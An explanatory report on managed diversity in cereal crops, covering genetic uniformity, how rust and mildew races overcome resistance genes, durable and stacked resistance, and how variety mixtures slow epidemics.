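# Managed diversity in agriculture through variety mixtures, multilines and the deployment of resistance genes

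## Uniform crops and how plant diseases spread

Managed diversity in agriculture is the deliberate use of genetic differences among plants of the same crop to limit damage from disease. Growers can sow several varieties together in one field. Breeders and governments can plan which disease-resistance genes to use in each region and year, and seed banks can keep old and wild types for later breeding. Plant pathologists developed most of these methods on cereals because the plants in a modern field, and often across a whole region, are nearly all alike, which makes them vulnerable to disease.

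Plants in a crop are alike partly because breeders get high yields by crossing and selecting superior plants. Identical plants also reach the same height, ripen together and give grain of one quality, which, as Castro (2001) points out in *Cultivar Mixtures*, makes the crop easier to harvest, market and process. Wheat, maize, rice, potatoes, soybeans and bananas are all typically grown this way. According to De Vallavieille-Pope (2004), in *Management of disease resistance diversity of cultivars of a species*, uniform crops came to dominate industrialised farming over the last hundred years or so because of mechanisation and higher yields. In the United Kingdom, ten varieties cover 75% of the wheat area, according to Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties* (2026).

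The drawback of uniformity is that a fungus able to infect one plant can infect its neighbour, and the next field, for as far as the same type is grown. Plant scientists call this condition genetic vulnerability, meaning that a crop is so uniform in some trait that one pathogen, pest or stress could damage most of it. The best-known example of such damage is the American maize epidemic of 1970.

### Why the plants of one cultivar are alike

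The unit of this uniformity is the cultivar, a named, bred form of a crop. The *International Code of Nomenclature for Cultivated Plants* (2018) defines a cultivar as an assemblage of plants that is selected for a character or combination of characters and stays distinct, uniform and stable in those characters when suitably propagated. Some national and international laws call the same thing a "variety", and this report uses the two words interchangeably.

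Wheat, barley and rice become uniform because they mostly pollinate themselves. Suppose a breeder crosses two wheats, and the offspring carries two different versions of a gene, A and a. When that plant fertilises itself, a quarter of its seeds are AA, a quarter are aa and half are Aa. The AA and aa plants breed true for that gene, while the Aa plants still produce mixed offspring. Each further generation of selfing halves the share of Aa plants, so after eight generations the average plant has two versions of only about 0.4% of the genes that differed between the parents. The breeder picks a line that breeds true for a good combination of genes and multiplies it, producing seeds that are almost genetically identical. 'Marquis' wheat is the Code's example of such a line.

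Hybrid maize is also uniform, but for a different reason. Breeders first inbreed two parent lines until each is nearly pure, then cross them. One parent's pollen is all alike, as are the other's egg cells, so every seed receives the same pair of gene sets. A hybrid plant has two versions of many genes, but all its neighbours have the same two. Seed saved from a hybrid field is genetically varied again, so growers buy fresh seed each year. Growers multiply potatoes and bananas from pieces of the parent plant, so every plant is a copy.

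Some cultivars are less uniform than this. The Code accepts seed from uncontrolled pollination if the plants still share a recognisable character, and it accepts a multiline, made up of several closely related lines, as a single cultivar. Uniformity in the legal or botanical sense therefore concerns the characters that define the cultivar, which may or may not include disease resistance.

### One disease cycle, and many

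Most research on crop mixtures deals with specialised fungi that live on cereal leaves and pass through many generations in a season. Mundt (2002), in *Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management*, lists chiefly the rusts and powdery mildews, with rice blast as a later addition. Rusts, mostly species of *Puccinia*, break through the leaf or stem in pustules of yellow, orange or brown spores. The three wheat rusts are yellow (or stripe) rust, leaf rust and stem rust. Powdery mildew, *Blumeria graminis*, covers the leaves of barley and wheat with a white, cottony growth. Rice blast, *Magnaporthe oryzae*, causes spots of dead tissue on the leaves and can also infect the panicle, the branched head that bears the grain. Mundt adds that resistant plants are often the only control farmers can afford for these diseases.

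A cycle starts when a spore lands on a leaf and germinates. Rust and blast spores need a damp surface to do this. A rust then grows a thread across the leaf and enters through one of the pores the plant uses to breathe, while mildew and blast push straight through the surface. The fungus feeds on the plant's cells for some days, or up to about two weeks in cool weather, before the infected spot, called a lesion, begins to shed spores. A lesion often sheds thousands of them. Wind drops most of these close by and carries a few very far. Nearly all die, but the few that reach a healthy leaf they can infect begin the next cycle.

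For the course of a season the number that counts is how many new lesions each old lesion produces. It is a product of four quantities:

new lesions per old lesion = spores released × share landing on the crop × share of those landing on a plant the fungus can infect × share of those that succeed

If the product is 10, one lesion becomes ten after one cycle, a hundred after two and a million after six. Plant pathologists call diseases that compound in this way polycyclic. In a field sown to one susceptible cultivar, the third factor is at its maximum of 1, because a spore can infect any plant it reaches. Halving the product to 5 would give about 15,600 lesions after six cycles instead of a million, so a twofold reduction in each cycle becomes a 64-fold reduction over the season.

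Growth cannot stay exponential, since a spore that lands on diseased tissue is wasted. Mundt describes how an epidemic slows as healthy leaf runs out, and the usual way to write this is the logistic equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − x)

where x is the diseased share of the leaf area and r is the rate of increase while disease is still rare. Take r = 0.2 per day as an illustration. Disease then needs about 23 days to climb from one ten-thousandth of the leaf area to 1%, and another 23 days to go from 1% to 50%. For the first half of that time the field looks healthy to anyone walking past.

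Castro says three things determine the size of an epidemic: the initial inoculum (the spores or other material that start it), the rate of increase and the length of the season. Uniformity within a field affects the rate, while uniformity across a district also affects the initial inoculum, because spores already adapted to the crop arrive from neighbouring fields.

### Resistance genes and races

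In the rusts, mildews and blast, single genes often determine whether a given spore can infect a given plant. The American plant pathologist Harold Henry Flor established this in flax and its rust fungus. He began working on flax diseases in 1931 at the US Department of Agriculture's post in Fargo, North Dakota, according to a biographical account from IS-MPMI, a society for the study of plants and microbes. According to a University of Edinburgh teaching page, his gene-for-gene hypothesis pairs each resistance gene in the plant with a specific gene in the fungus, called an avirulence gene. Infection fails if the plant has the resistance gene and the fungus has the matching avirulence gene. If either is missing, that pair offers no protection.

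Later molecular work explained the pairing. Macmillan's *Specific immunity is genetically determined* describes how avirulence genes code for effectors, molecules that the fungus releases during infection, while resistance genes code for receptors that bind them. Each receptor detects one specific effector, so a fungus that loses or alters that effector is no longer detected by it. This one-to-one scheme is a simplification even for flax rust, where a few pairs also involve another fungal gene that inhibits the reaction. It still describes the cereal diseases well enough for breeders to plan with it.

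Three terms follow from this. A major resistance gene is a single gene that stops some strains of a pathogen completely and others not at all. Virulence, which in ordinary speech means severity, here means a pathogen's ability to infect plants that carry a given resistance gene. A race is a group of strains defined by which resistance genes they can overcome. With two resistance genes, R1 and R2, there are four possible races:

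| Resistance genes in the plant | Race 0 (virulent on neither gene) | Race 1 (virulent on R1) | Race 2 (virulent on R2) | Race 1,2 (virulent on both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | diseased | diseased | diseased | diseased |
| R1 | healthy | diseased | healthy | diseased |
| R2 | healthy | healthy | diseased | diseased |
| R1 and R2 | healthy | healthy | healthy | diseased |

One working pair is enough to keep a plant healthy, so a race can cause disease only if it has virulence on every resistance gene in the plant. Race 1,2, a complex race, infects every plant in the table. To identify the race of an unknown strain, laboratories put it on a set of plant lines with known resistance genes and infer its race from which lines fall ill. The British survey of cereal pathogens uses 18 wheat lines for yellow rust.

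Plants also have partial resistance, which slows disease without stopping it and usually works against all races. It is not included in the table, and many breeding programmes also leave it out because a major gene gives a clear result that is easy to select. Nick Bird of the breeding company KWS told Farmers Weekly that major genes are far easier to deploy but can mask the activity of other genes. A breeder cannot tell from a disease-free plant how it would fare without its major gene.

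### Three levels of monoculture

The number of varieties grown is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a crop is to disease. In *Variety Mixtures in Theory and Practice*, the British plant pathologist Martin Wolfe separated monoculture into three levels. Species monoculture is growing one species, such as wheat, over large areas, often year after year. Variety monoculture is growing a single variety of that species continuously over large areas. In resistance monoculture, farmers may grow many varieties, but these share the same resistance to a particular pathogen, so a strain that overcomes it can infect them all. Wolfe found an example in East German barley in the 1980s, where growers used many varieties but a good number of them contained the same resistance genes.

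Official testing does little to prevent genetic uniformity across varieties. To count as distinct, a new variety must differ clearly and consistently from every known one, but guidance from UPOV, the international union for the protection of new plant varieties, allows the difference to be in a trait such as stem length and does not require it to have commercial value. Two wheats can therefore qualify as separate varieties even if they rely on the same single gene for rust resistance.

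Breeders took a gene called Yr15 from wild emmer, a relative of wheat, and used it widely in British wheat from the late 1990s. It gave nearly complete protection from yellow rust for about three decades. In late winter and early spring 2025, unusually heavy rust appeared in north-east England on varieties with high resistance ratings. *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust*, a report on the outbreak, describes rust samples from three of them, KWS Dawsum, Champion and KWS Palladium. All three samples were virulent on Yr15. According to UC Davis's summary of the paper, genotyping then found the gene in every previously resistant variety tested. A farmer who had sown Dawsum in one field and Champion in the next had therefore planted two varieties that the same rust could attack.

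The John Innes Centre's *Rapid response launched to tackle new yellow rust strains threatening UK wheat* reports that more than half of the country's wheat area is at risk, including the three best-selling varieties, which make up a third of the market. This figure measures exposure rather than lost grain, and farmers can still spray fungicide, though the centre warns that the harvest would come to depend heavily on it. Aarhus University's *Yr15-virulence in Yellow Rust Confirmed in Continental Europe* (2025) reports the same virulence from several cultivars and sites on the continent. The university's rust laboratory had previously seen it only once, in 2002, among thousands of samples from more than 50 countries.

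Growers would have had difficulty seeing the overlap beforehand. The British list of recommended varieties bases its disease ratings on what observers see in field trials, and Paul Gosling, who manages the list, told Farmers Weekly that breeders do not always provide the genetic basis of a variety's resistance. Growers therefore cannot tell from the ratings alone whether two top-rated varieties rely on the same resistance gene or on different ones.

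### Where diversity can go

Growing a different species would break up uniformity at all three levels, but Wolfe thought species monoculture would be hard to change in the short term, and most work has focused on diversity within one crop. Farmers can mix varieties or closely related lines in a single field, which lowers the share of spores that land on a plant they can infect. They can also grow different varieties in different fields and regions, so that most spores arriving from neighbouring fields belong to races that cannot infect the crop. Mundt describes tables that British advisers have published for this purpose, which sort cereal varieties into diversification groups according to the rust and mildew races then in circulation. De Vallavieille-Pope considers mixing within the field the most efficient way to slow an epidemic, though choosing a different variety for the next field is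 easier for the farmer and the grain buyer.

Growers can also diversify crops over time by sowing varieties with different resistance genes from one year to the next, so that a pathogen race favoured by last season's crop meets different plants.

Seed collections also preserve diversity. The Watkins collection, which dates from the 1920s and 1930s, holds landraces, the traditional wheats that farmers kept before modern breeding. In *Watkins landraces contain novel sources of Puccinia striiformis f. sp. tritici*, Lewis and Saunders exposed 33 of these wheats to the new Yr15-breaking rust, and 32 resisted it. Earlier tests had already shown that all 33 resisted the group of races from which the new strain descends, so they were not a random sample. Breeders can still search up to 32 of them for new resistance genes. Bird estimates that a new variety takes around ten years to develop, so until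 then farmers will have to rely on the resistance genes in the wheat they already grow.

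## Why resistance genes fail and what makes resistance last

Some resistance genes fail within a few seasons and others last for decades. Crown rust resistance in oat cultivars often lasts five years or less, while the wheat gene Lr34 has slowed rust for more than fifty. Breeders choosing genes for a variety that will take ten years to develop would like to know beforehand which ones will last, but no test can yet predict this.

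### The boom-and-bust cycle

The cycle begins when a breeder crosses a new major resistance gene into a high-yielding cultivar. The plants stay free of disease in trials, farmers buy the seed and the area grows. Spores of the common races die on the new cultivar, but a few spores in the region are already virulent on the new gene. Virulence gives them little advantage while the cultivar is rare, because nearly every spore lands on some other cultivar that any race can infect, but the advantage becomes large as the cultivar spreads.

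A simple calculation gives the size of the advantage. Suppose a share f of the crop has the new gene, spores land at random and virulence costs the fungus nothing. An ordinary spore can then infect only 1 − f of the plants it reaches, while a virulent one can infect them all. The ratio of virulent to ordinary lesions therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f) in each disease cycle. If one lesion in a million is virulent at the start, the virulent race needs this long to reach half the population:

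| Share of the crop with the gene | Factor per cycle | Cycles to reach half | Seasons, at six cycles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 131 | about 22 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | between 3 and 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 1 |

In the field, most spores land near the plant that produced them, so no cultivar will follow this timetable exactly. But the more widely farmers grow a resistance gene, the sooner it is likely to fail. Breeders then release cultivars with a different gene, farmers switch to them, and the cycle repeats.

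### Race 15B and oat crown rust

The best-documented case is stem rust of wheat in North America. According to *Identification of wheat stem rust resistance genes in wheat cultivars*, the widespread growing of 'Marquis' in Canada from 1912 led to the 1916 stem rust outbreak, the worst on record in Canada and the United States. Breeders turned to resistant wheats, including 'Thatcher', which was released in 1934. According to Hayes (2009), in *The Development of Plant Breeding at Minnesota*, 'Thatcher' covered 71% of Minnesota's spring wheat area in 1939 and 17 million acres (about 7 million hectares) across North America in 1941.

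Growers of durum, the hard wheat used for pasta, also had resistant varieties. In western Canada they relied heavily on Carleton and Stewart, which both got their resistance from a single source, Vernal emmer. In a history published by the Government of Canada (1961), the chapter on 1938 to 1949 is titled "The Years of Immunity".

Resistant wheats had kept fields in the United States almost clear of stem rust for 15 years when a new race, 15B, appeared from Pennsylvania to Texas in the summer of 1950, according to Time's *Race 15B*. It attacked every commercial variety, and durum growers lost 10 million bushels. In western Canada, *The inheritance of resistance to race 15B of stem rust* dates the first report of the race to 1946 and describes it as widespread by 1951. Stakman, Wright and colleagues record in *Report of the wheat stem rust conference at University Farm* that American and Canadian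 scientists met in November 1950 to pool what they knew about sources of resistance. The epidemics of 1953 and 1954 still destroyed nearly all the durum in western Canada. Heermann and Stoa (1956) described four replacement varieties for North Dakota in *New Durum Wheats Resistant to 15B* in January 1956, after durum growers there had waited more than five years.

The same thing happened in Ethiopia in 2013. The country's most widely grown wheat, Digalu, relied on the resistance gene SrTmp, and a stem rust race virulent on that gene caused losses close to 100% in the cultivar, according to *Wheat Stem Rust Back in Europe*. Spanner, Henningsen and colleagues (2026), in *Allelic variation of Avr genes in highly virulent strains*, note that scientists had already found the same race in Turkey in 2012.

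The cycle of new resistance genes and matching virulence runs faster in crown rust of oats, caused by *Puccinia coronata*. Carson (2009), in *Crown Rust Development and Selection for Virulence in Puccinia coronata*, reports that North American breeders first used resistance genes from cultivated oats, until virulence to most of them was nearly universal in the fungus. They then turned to genes from a wild oat, *Avena sterilis*, which often last five years or less. Some breeders have now turned to black oat, which has fewer sets of chromosomes and is hard to cross with the crop. Losses to crown rust between 1996 and 2005 averaged 2.2% in the upper Midwest and 3.2% in the southern plains, but reached 20% in Louisiana in 1997.

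Breeders cannot simply return to older resistance genes after farmers have stopped growing them for a while. If virulence made the fungus less fit, it would fade once the matching gene was no longer grown. Carson reports that crown rust strains carry many virulences they do not need, with no obvious loss of fitness, and that the average number per strain in the United States has kept rising.

But a bust is not inevitable. Madsen, a wheat released for its resistance to stripe rust and a stem disease, was the most widely grown wheat in the American Pacific Northwest from 1991 to 2004, according to *'Madsen' wheat as source of disease resistance* (2020). For north-west Europe, *Breeding cereals with durable resistance* describes the era of boom and bust as "for the most part long gone". That seems a fair description of the trend, but the failure of Yr15 shows that a longer boom can leave more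 varieties dependent on one gene.

### Durable resistance and the problem of hindsight

The British plant pathologist Roy Johnson gave breeders the usual term for resistance that escapes the cycle, "durable resistance". His letter *Durable Resistance* (1981) defined it as resistance that has stayed effective despite widespread and prolonged use, and he later restated the definition in *Classical Plant Breeding for Durable Resistance to Diseases*. Kwiatek, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026), in *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)*, add the condition that the environment must favour the disease. All of these conditions matter, because a gene has not had a real test if it is grown on only a few hundred hectares, where it is exposed to few spores, or in a dry region, where it may hardly encounter the disease at all.

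The definition of durable resistance doesn't specify how many genes are involved or how they work, and Johnson concluded from the known cases that durable resistance has no single genetic model. The definition also describes only past performance. A trial can expose a plant to every race a laboratory has stored, but the race that will overcome its resistance in commercial fields may not exist yet.

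The rice gene Pigm illustrates the difference between broad and durable resistance. In *Development of Rice Variety With Durable and Broad-Spectrum Resistance to Blast Disease*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2022) bred it into two Chinese varieties, and the resulting lines resisted at least 98% of the 184 blast fungus strains tested. This is impressive, especially because several older genes are gradually failing in the same province. However, despite the paper's title, the first new variety from this work cannot yet count as durable under Johnson's definition, because the authorities approved it only in 2021.

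Resistance that has lasted for decades can also fail in one region while remaining effective in others. The barley gene Rpg1 reached American farmers in 1942 in the variety Kindred. *Pyramiding rpg4- and Rpg1-Mediated Stem Rust Resistance in Barley* reports that it was effective against most North American stem rust for nearly 80 years, even though a race that could overcome it appeared in North Dakota in 1989 and became the most common race in the northern states. Of 100 strains collected from diseased barley in eastern Washington in 2019, 99 could infect a cultivar with Rpg1, according to *Identification and association mapping of sources of stem rust resistance*.

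### Partial resistance: Lr34 and Sr2

The most promising candidates in wheat are partial resistance genes. The longest-studied is Lr34, which has stayed effective through more than 50 years of widespread use. It works mainly in adult plants, and against leaf rust, yellow rust, stem rust and powdery mildew. (Because different groups found it while studying different diseases, it is also called Yr18, Sr57 and Pm38.)

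Lr34 codes for a transporter, a protein that moves substances across the cell's outer membrane, rather than a receptor. Kwiatek and colleagues describe experiments in which the resistant form exported sinapyl alcohol, a building block of lignin, the material that stiffens plant cell walls. Wheat with the resistant form had thicker walls, and less fungus got through them. The transporter also moves abscisic acid, a plant hormone, and it is still unclear how much each function contributes to resistance.

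Lr34 has probably lasted partly because a rust can't get through a thicker wall by losing one effector, which is enough to escape a receptor. The rust also gains less by adapting to partial resistance. On a plant with an effective major gene, ordinary spores leave no offspring, so a virulent mutant has no competition. If a partial gene halves the number of new lesions, a mutant that fully overcomes it produces only twice as many per cycle as the ordinary rust. Partial resistance can still erode, and Kwiatek and colleagues cite documented cases.

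One partial resistance gene is rarely enough. In field tests of leaf rust, wheat lines with only the major gene Lr13 had a disease severity of 84.3%, lines with only Lr34 had 23.8% and lines with both had 17.7%. When disease pressure is high, Lr34 alone leaves too much rust for a farmer. Breeders therefore combine partial resistance genes, and four or five together usually make a plant nearly immune. CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat breeding centre based in Mexico, has extensively used Lr34 with at least two or three other slow-rusting genes. *The evolving battle between yellow rust and wheat* describes this combination as durable against yellow rust.

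The effects of partial resistance genes do not always add up, however. Jost, Outram and colleagues (2023), in *Plant and pathogen genomics*, report that Lr34 and another transporter gene, Lr67, give no more protection together than either does alone. Lr34 can also harm the plant by making the tips of the upper leaves die early. When researchers put a form of Lr34 that was always strongly active into barley, the plants grew poorly, but a version that switched on only during infection kept the resistance without the stunting.

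Breeders have used Sr2 against stem rust for even longer. The South Dakota breeder Edgar McFadden brought it into bread wheat by crossing emmer with the variety Marquis during the First World War, and his variety Hope passed it on to many later wheats, including those that Norman Borlaug bred in Mexico. Like Lr34, it protects adult plants and only slows the disease, so breeders use it with other partial genes. They have often tracked it by eye, because plants with Sr2 tend to develop dark patches on the stem and the husks around the grain. Less is known about how the gene works.

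### A broken gene that stops mildew: mlo

The barley gene mlo is also durable, but it gives almost complete protection against powdery mildew on its own. It is a damaged version of the normal gene, Mlo, which codes for a membrane protein that the fungus needs to enter the cell. When both copies are damaged, the plant builds a plug of wall material beneath the point of attack, and the fungus usually fails to get through. German researchers produced the first mlo mutant with X-rays in the early 1940s, and others later found a natural form in Ethiopian barley. Breeders have used mlo widely in European spring barley since about 1980, and no race that overcomes it has become established in farmers' fields.

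A fungus overcomes an ordinary resistance gene through a mutation that breaks one of its own genes, and such mutations are common. To overcome mlo, it would have to evolve a new way into the barley cell, which is much harder. But early mlo lines developed dead spots on their leaves and yielded less, and mlo can make barley more susceptible to some other fungi. Breeders had to find genetic backgrounds in which these side effects were tolerable.

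Bread wheat has three sets of chromosomes from three ancestors, so it has three versions of Mlo, and all three must be disabled to make the plant resistant. Researchers did this with gene editing in 2014. Kwiatek and colleagues note that such edits often slow growth, but that one deletion, which also switched on a neighbouring sugar-transporter gene, gave resistance with no loss of growth or yield.

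### The arithmetic of pyramids

Breeders can also put several major genes into the same plant, which they call a pyramid or stack. The usual argument for doing so is a calculation. Suppose one spore in 100,000 has a new mutation that gives it virulence on gene R1, and one in 100,000 has a new mutation that gives it virulence on gene R2. If the mutations are independent, the chance that one spore has both is

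1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

or one in 10 billion. To see what this buys, imagine a district that produces a trillion spores in a season, of which one in 10,000 starts a lesion. Against R1 alone there would be 10 million virulent spores and about 1,000 lesions. Against R1 and R2 together there would be 100 virulent spores and on average 0.01 lesions, or one lesion in a hundred such seasons.

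The rate of one in 100,000 is a round number, and in rusts the actual rate depends on how many working copies of the avirulence gene a strain has. A rust spore has two nuclei, each with its own copy of every avirulence gene, and one working copy is normally enough for the plant to detect the fungus. Jost and colleagues point out that a strain with two working copies needs two mutations to escape detection, while a strain with one copy already broken needs only one more. Spanner and colleagues found that a strain from Sicily, where stem rust had broken out on durum in 2016, was missing both copies of the gene AvrSr13, so wheats that relied on Sr13 could not detect it.

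The calculation fails if farmers also grow R1 or R2 on its own. Suppose one popular cultivar has only R1. A race gains virulence on R1 through a single mutation and multiplies across that cultivar's fields. If this race produces a trillion spores, one in 100,000 will also gain virulence on R2. That is 10 million spores able to infect the pyramid, compared with 100 in the original calculation, because the fungus multiplied between the two mutations. Stem rust did much the same when strains that had already overcome the wheat gene Sr31 went on to overcome Sr24 and Sr36, which breeders had used to replace Sr31.

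A pyramid may then add little protection, as the Washington barley strains show. Before 2019, Rpg1 combined with a second resistance locus, RMRL, had stopped every known strain of stem rust. In the Washington sample, 99% of strains were virulent on Rpg1, 16% on RMRL and 10% on the combination, so RMRL provided nearly all the remaining protection.

A pathogen can also overcome two resistance genes through sexual reproduction. If a race virulent on R1 mates with a race virulent on R2, their descendants can inherit both virulences without any new mutation. In fungi with one copy of each gene, such as powdery mildew, a quarter of the offspring will have both if the two genes are on different chromosomes. Rusts need two rounds of mating. The first generation has one broken and one working copy of each gene, so it can infect neither R1 nor R2 plants. When these offspring mate with each other, one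 in 16 of the next generation has both virulences, compared with a one in 10 billion chance of both arising by mutation.

Rusts can mate only on a second host plant. For crown rust this is buckthorn, a shrub common near oat fields in the north-central United States, and for stem rust it is barberry. *Tackling the re-emergence of wheat stem rust in Western Europe* explains that governments in Europe and North America ran campaigns to remove barberry partly in the hope that resistant wheats would last longer. *A Genome-Wide Association Study of Field and Seedling Response* reports a large fall in the number of American stem rust races since 1960 and credits resistant varieties and barberry removal together for controlling the disease, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Jost and colleagues doubt that stacking resistance genes is wise for some diseases. The fungus that causes blackleg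 in canola mates so freely in Australia, and can already overcome so many of the available genes, that a stack could encourage strains that overcome every gene in it.

A pyramid may give less resistance than you would expect from its genes, even before the fungus evolves. Some versions of the wheat mildew gene Pm3 suppress another gene, Pm8, in seedlings, although the plant makes both proteins. With most combinations of leaf rust genes, disease is about as severe as with the best of those genes alone. Many pathologists expect a pyramid to last longer if its genes work in different ways, for example a receptor combined with a transporter. This is plausible, but Kwiatek and colleagues know of no experiment that has compared how long such combinations last.

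### Transgenic stacks in wheat

Pyramids are also hard to breed. If a plant with five resistance genes on five different chromosomes is crossed with an ordinary variety, only one in 32 of the true-breeding offspring will have all five. One scheme to combine 12 genes in a single wheat needed 20 generations. Genetic engineers keep the genes together by joining them on one piece of DNA and inserting it at one place in the genome, so half of the true-breeding offspring inherit the whole set.

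In *A five-transgene cassette confers broad-spectrum resistance to a fungal rust pathogen*, Luo, Xie and colleagues stacked four major stem rust genes (Sr22, Sr35, Sr45 and Sr50) with one partial gene, Sr55 (also called Lr67). They used a bacterium that naturally inserts DNA into plants to carry the stack into wheat. Jost and colleagues, whose team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, took part in the work, report that about 5% of the first transformed plants received all the genes. Stacks of seven and eight genes broke up during insertion.

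The five-gene wheat was highly resistant in the field, but it could have been resistant even if only one of the genes worked. The researchers therefore took single cells from the plants and made them produce one fungal effector at a time, together with a fluorescent protein. If the matching receptor worked, the cell died and stopped glowing. For Sr55, which detects no effector, they relied on its effect against leaf rust, which the other four genes do not protect against. The tests showed that at least four of the five genes worked.

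A strain from Italy was virulent on three of the five genes in the stack, Sr35, Sr45 and Sr50. It belonged to the same race, TTRTF, as the strain from Sicily. Against it, a field of five-gene wheat would have had one major gene and one partial gene left. Sr50 still stopped the strain that Spanner and colleagues tested. Two strains of the same race can differ in their virulence on genes outside the standard set of test lines.

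In 2025, *CRISPR-mediated genome editing of wheat for enhancing disease resistance* still listed construct size among the method's problems. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *No Cost of Resistance in Wheat Gene Stack Lines*, worked around this limit by combining two five-gene stacks at separate places in the genome. The plants have ten transgenes but nine different resistance genes, because Sr22 is in both stacks. The genes were still active after eight generations, and the wheat was highly resistant in the field. In two seasons of trials without disease, the researchers found no consistent difference in agronomic performance from wheat without the stacks. This is good evidence against the common worry that resistance must reduce yield, at least for these genes in the two wheats tested. Showing that the resistance is durable would take decades of use over a large area, and one of the nine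 genes, Sr13c, already fails against the strain from Sicily.

The rules on genetically modified crops also restrict where farmers could grow such wheat. *A recombined Sr26 and Sr61 disease resistance gene stack in wheat* describes a smaller stack that avoids those rules. Its two genes sit on one piece of chromosome from a wild grass, so ordinary breeding can move them as a unit. Either kind of stack will weaken if other breeders release its genes one by one. Jost and colleagues suggest filling future stacks with genes from plants that cannot be crossed with wheat. Such genes could enter wheat only by genetic engineering, and patent owners could then prevent anyone from growing them singly.

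## How mixing plant types slows an epidemic

A mixture spreads resistance genes across different plants in the same field, whereas a pyramid puts several into every plant. The mixture slows an epidemic mainly by lowering the share of spores that land on a plant they can infect. It does not kill the fungus as a fungicide would, so the field will still have some disease.

A mixture slows an epidemic only if its plants differ in their resistance to the races present, which Mundt calls functional diversity. Mixing British wheats that all rely on Yr15 would therefore do little against the new yellow rust.

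### Dilution and the barrier effect

Plant pathologists call the loss of spores on plants they cannot infect the dilution effect. Burdon and Chilvers (1977), in *Controlled environment experiments on epidemic rates of barley mildew in different mixtures*, measured it by growing barley among wheat, which barley mildew cannot infect. They kept the overall density of plants the same and varied the share of barley. The epidemic slowed as that share fell, according to the equation

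r_m = r_s + c ln m

where r_m is the rate of increase in the mixture, r_s the rate in pure barley, m the share of barley plants and c a constant. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the mixture always has the lower rate. Control treatments showed that most of the slowing came from the lower density of barley plants. In small field plots, too, the rate of increase depended directly on barley's share of the stand, according to *Rates of increase of barley mildew in mixed stands*.

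Resistant plants also intercept spores that would otherwise have reached a susceptible plant. In a field, this barrier effect is hard to separate from dilution, because replacing a susceptible plant with a resistant one does both. Vidal, Lusley and colleagues (2017), in *Cultivar architecture modulates spore dispersal by rain splash*, studied it indoors with Septoria tritici blotch, a wheat leaf disease that spreads mainly in splashing rain. They let drops fall from a 9-metre tower into a tray of spores beside three rows of wheat, so every stand received the same splash. A leafy resistant variety intercepted about 93% of the spores and a thinner susceptible one about 80%, so nearly three times as many got past the thinner plants.

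The researchers also tested a mixture with three resistant plants to each susceptible one. In the row nearest the tray, the lesion area on susceptible plants was 0.08 square centimetres, compared with 0.20 in a pure stand. Susceptible plants in the second row had no disease. These figures are rough because the experiment covered a single round of infection with two repetitions. They suggest that breeders could choose mixture partners for their leaves as well as their resistance genes.

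### Induced resistance and compensation

A spore that fails to infect a plant can still trigger the plant's defences. The leaf around the point of attack then temporarily resists even races that could normally infect it. This is called induced resistance, and de Vallavieille-Pope describes a field experiment that separated its effect from that of dilution.

One experiment measured induced resistance, in which spores that cannot infect a plant trigger its defences. It used two strains of yellow rust, only the first of which could infect the wheat variety Slejpner. Researchers grew Slejpner in two mixtures, each with two parts of another wheat. In one mixture the other wheat was Estica, which resisted both strains, so it diluted the spores without producing any. In the other it was Arcane, on which the second strain could multiply and spread spores to Slejpner. The difference in disease on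 Slejpner between the two mixtures therefore measured induced resistance. De Vallavieille-Pope attributes to induced resistance a 20–40% reduction of yellow rust in wheat mixtures and a 24% reduction of powdery mildew in barley mixtures. Mundt cites a wheat study in which it accounted for about 30% of the total reduction in yellow rust. A mixture of one susceptible variety and one immune variety gets little of this benefit, because no strain multiplies on the immune plants.

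Healthy plants can also compensate for diseased neighbours. A wheat plant with a stunted neighbour produces more side shoots, called tillers, and fills the gap. If the healthy plant is resistant, the share of susceptible leaf in the field shrinks. Garrett and Mundt (1999), in *Epidemiology in Mixed Host Populations*, report that extra tillering sometimes explained a very large part of the fall in yellow rust. In other cases, the susceptible wheat was the stronger competitor, and the mixture had more disease than expected. When each wheat variety was susceptible to at least one race of the rust fungus, extra tillering hardly affected disease, probably because a variety that became more common also became more diseased.

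Genetic differences between varieties outside the known resistance genes also reduce disease. Wolfe and his colleagues compared barley mixtures whose components had the same major resistance genes with mixtures whose components had different ones. According to Mundt, they estimated that the other genetic differences reduced powdery mildew by a further 33%. One likely reason is that a strain adapts slightly to the variety on which it multiplies, so its spores do less well on others.

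### Leonard's model

In 1969 the plant pathologist K. J. Leonard, studying stem rust in oats, worked out how the effect of dilution builds up over a season. His model assumes one race of the fungus, two kinds of plant (susceptible and immune), spores that land at random, and an unlimited supply of healthy leaf tissue.

Suppose each lesion in a pure stand of susceptible plants produces R new lesions per generation. If disease starts at a level x₀, it will reach x₀Rⁿ after n generations. In a mixture where only a share m of the plants is susceptible, only a share m of the spores lands on a susceptible plant. Each lesion then produces mR new ones, and disease on the susceptible plants reaches x₀(mR)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives

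disease in the mixture ÷ disease in the pure stand = (mR)ⁿ ÷ Rⁿ = mⁿ

The number of spores per lesion cancels out, leaving only the share of susceptible plants and the number of generations:

| Susceptible plants | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |

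Replacing the first fifth of the susceptible plants with resistant ones removes about three-quarters of the disease on the remaining susceptible plants after six generations, so each further resistant plant reduces disease by less. The formula also implies that mixtures should work better against diseases with short generations, such as powdery mildew, than against those with long ones. It agrees with Burdon and Chilvers's equation, in which the constant c would be 1 divided by the length of a generation.

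Many varieties in real mixtures are only partly resistant. For these, Garrett and Mundt give an approximate version of the formula, [m + (1 − m)z]ⁿ, where z is the susceptibility of the more resistant variety as a fraction of the other's. If half the plants are susceptible and the rest are half as susceptible, disease after three generations is 42% of that in a pure stand of the susceptible variety, compared with 12.5% if the rest are immune. The more resistant variety also receives more spores than it would on its own, so it can become more diseased. In field trials reported by Mundt, such mixtures reduced disease in some cases and increased it in others, and sometimes the same mixture did both in different years.

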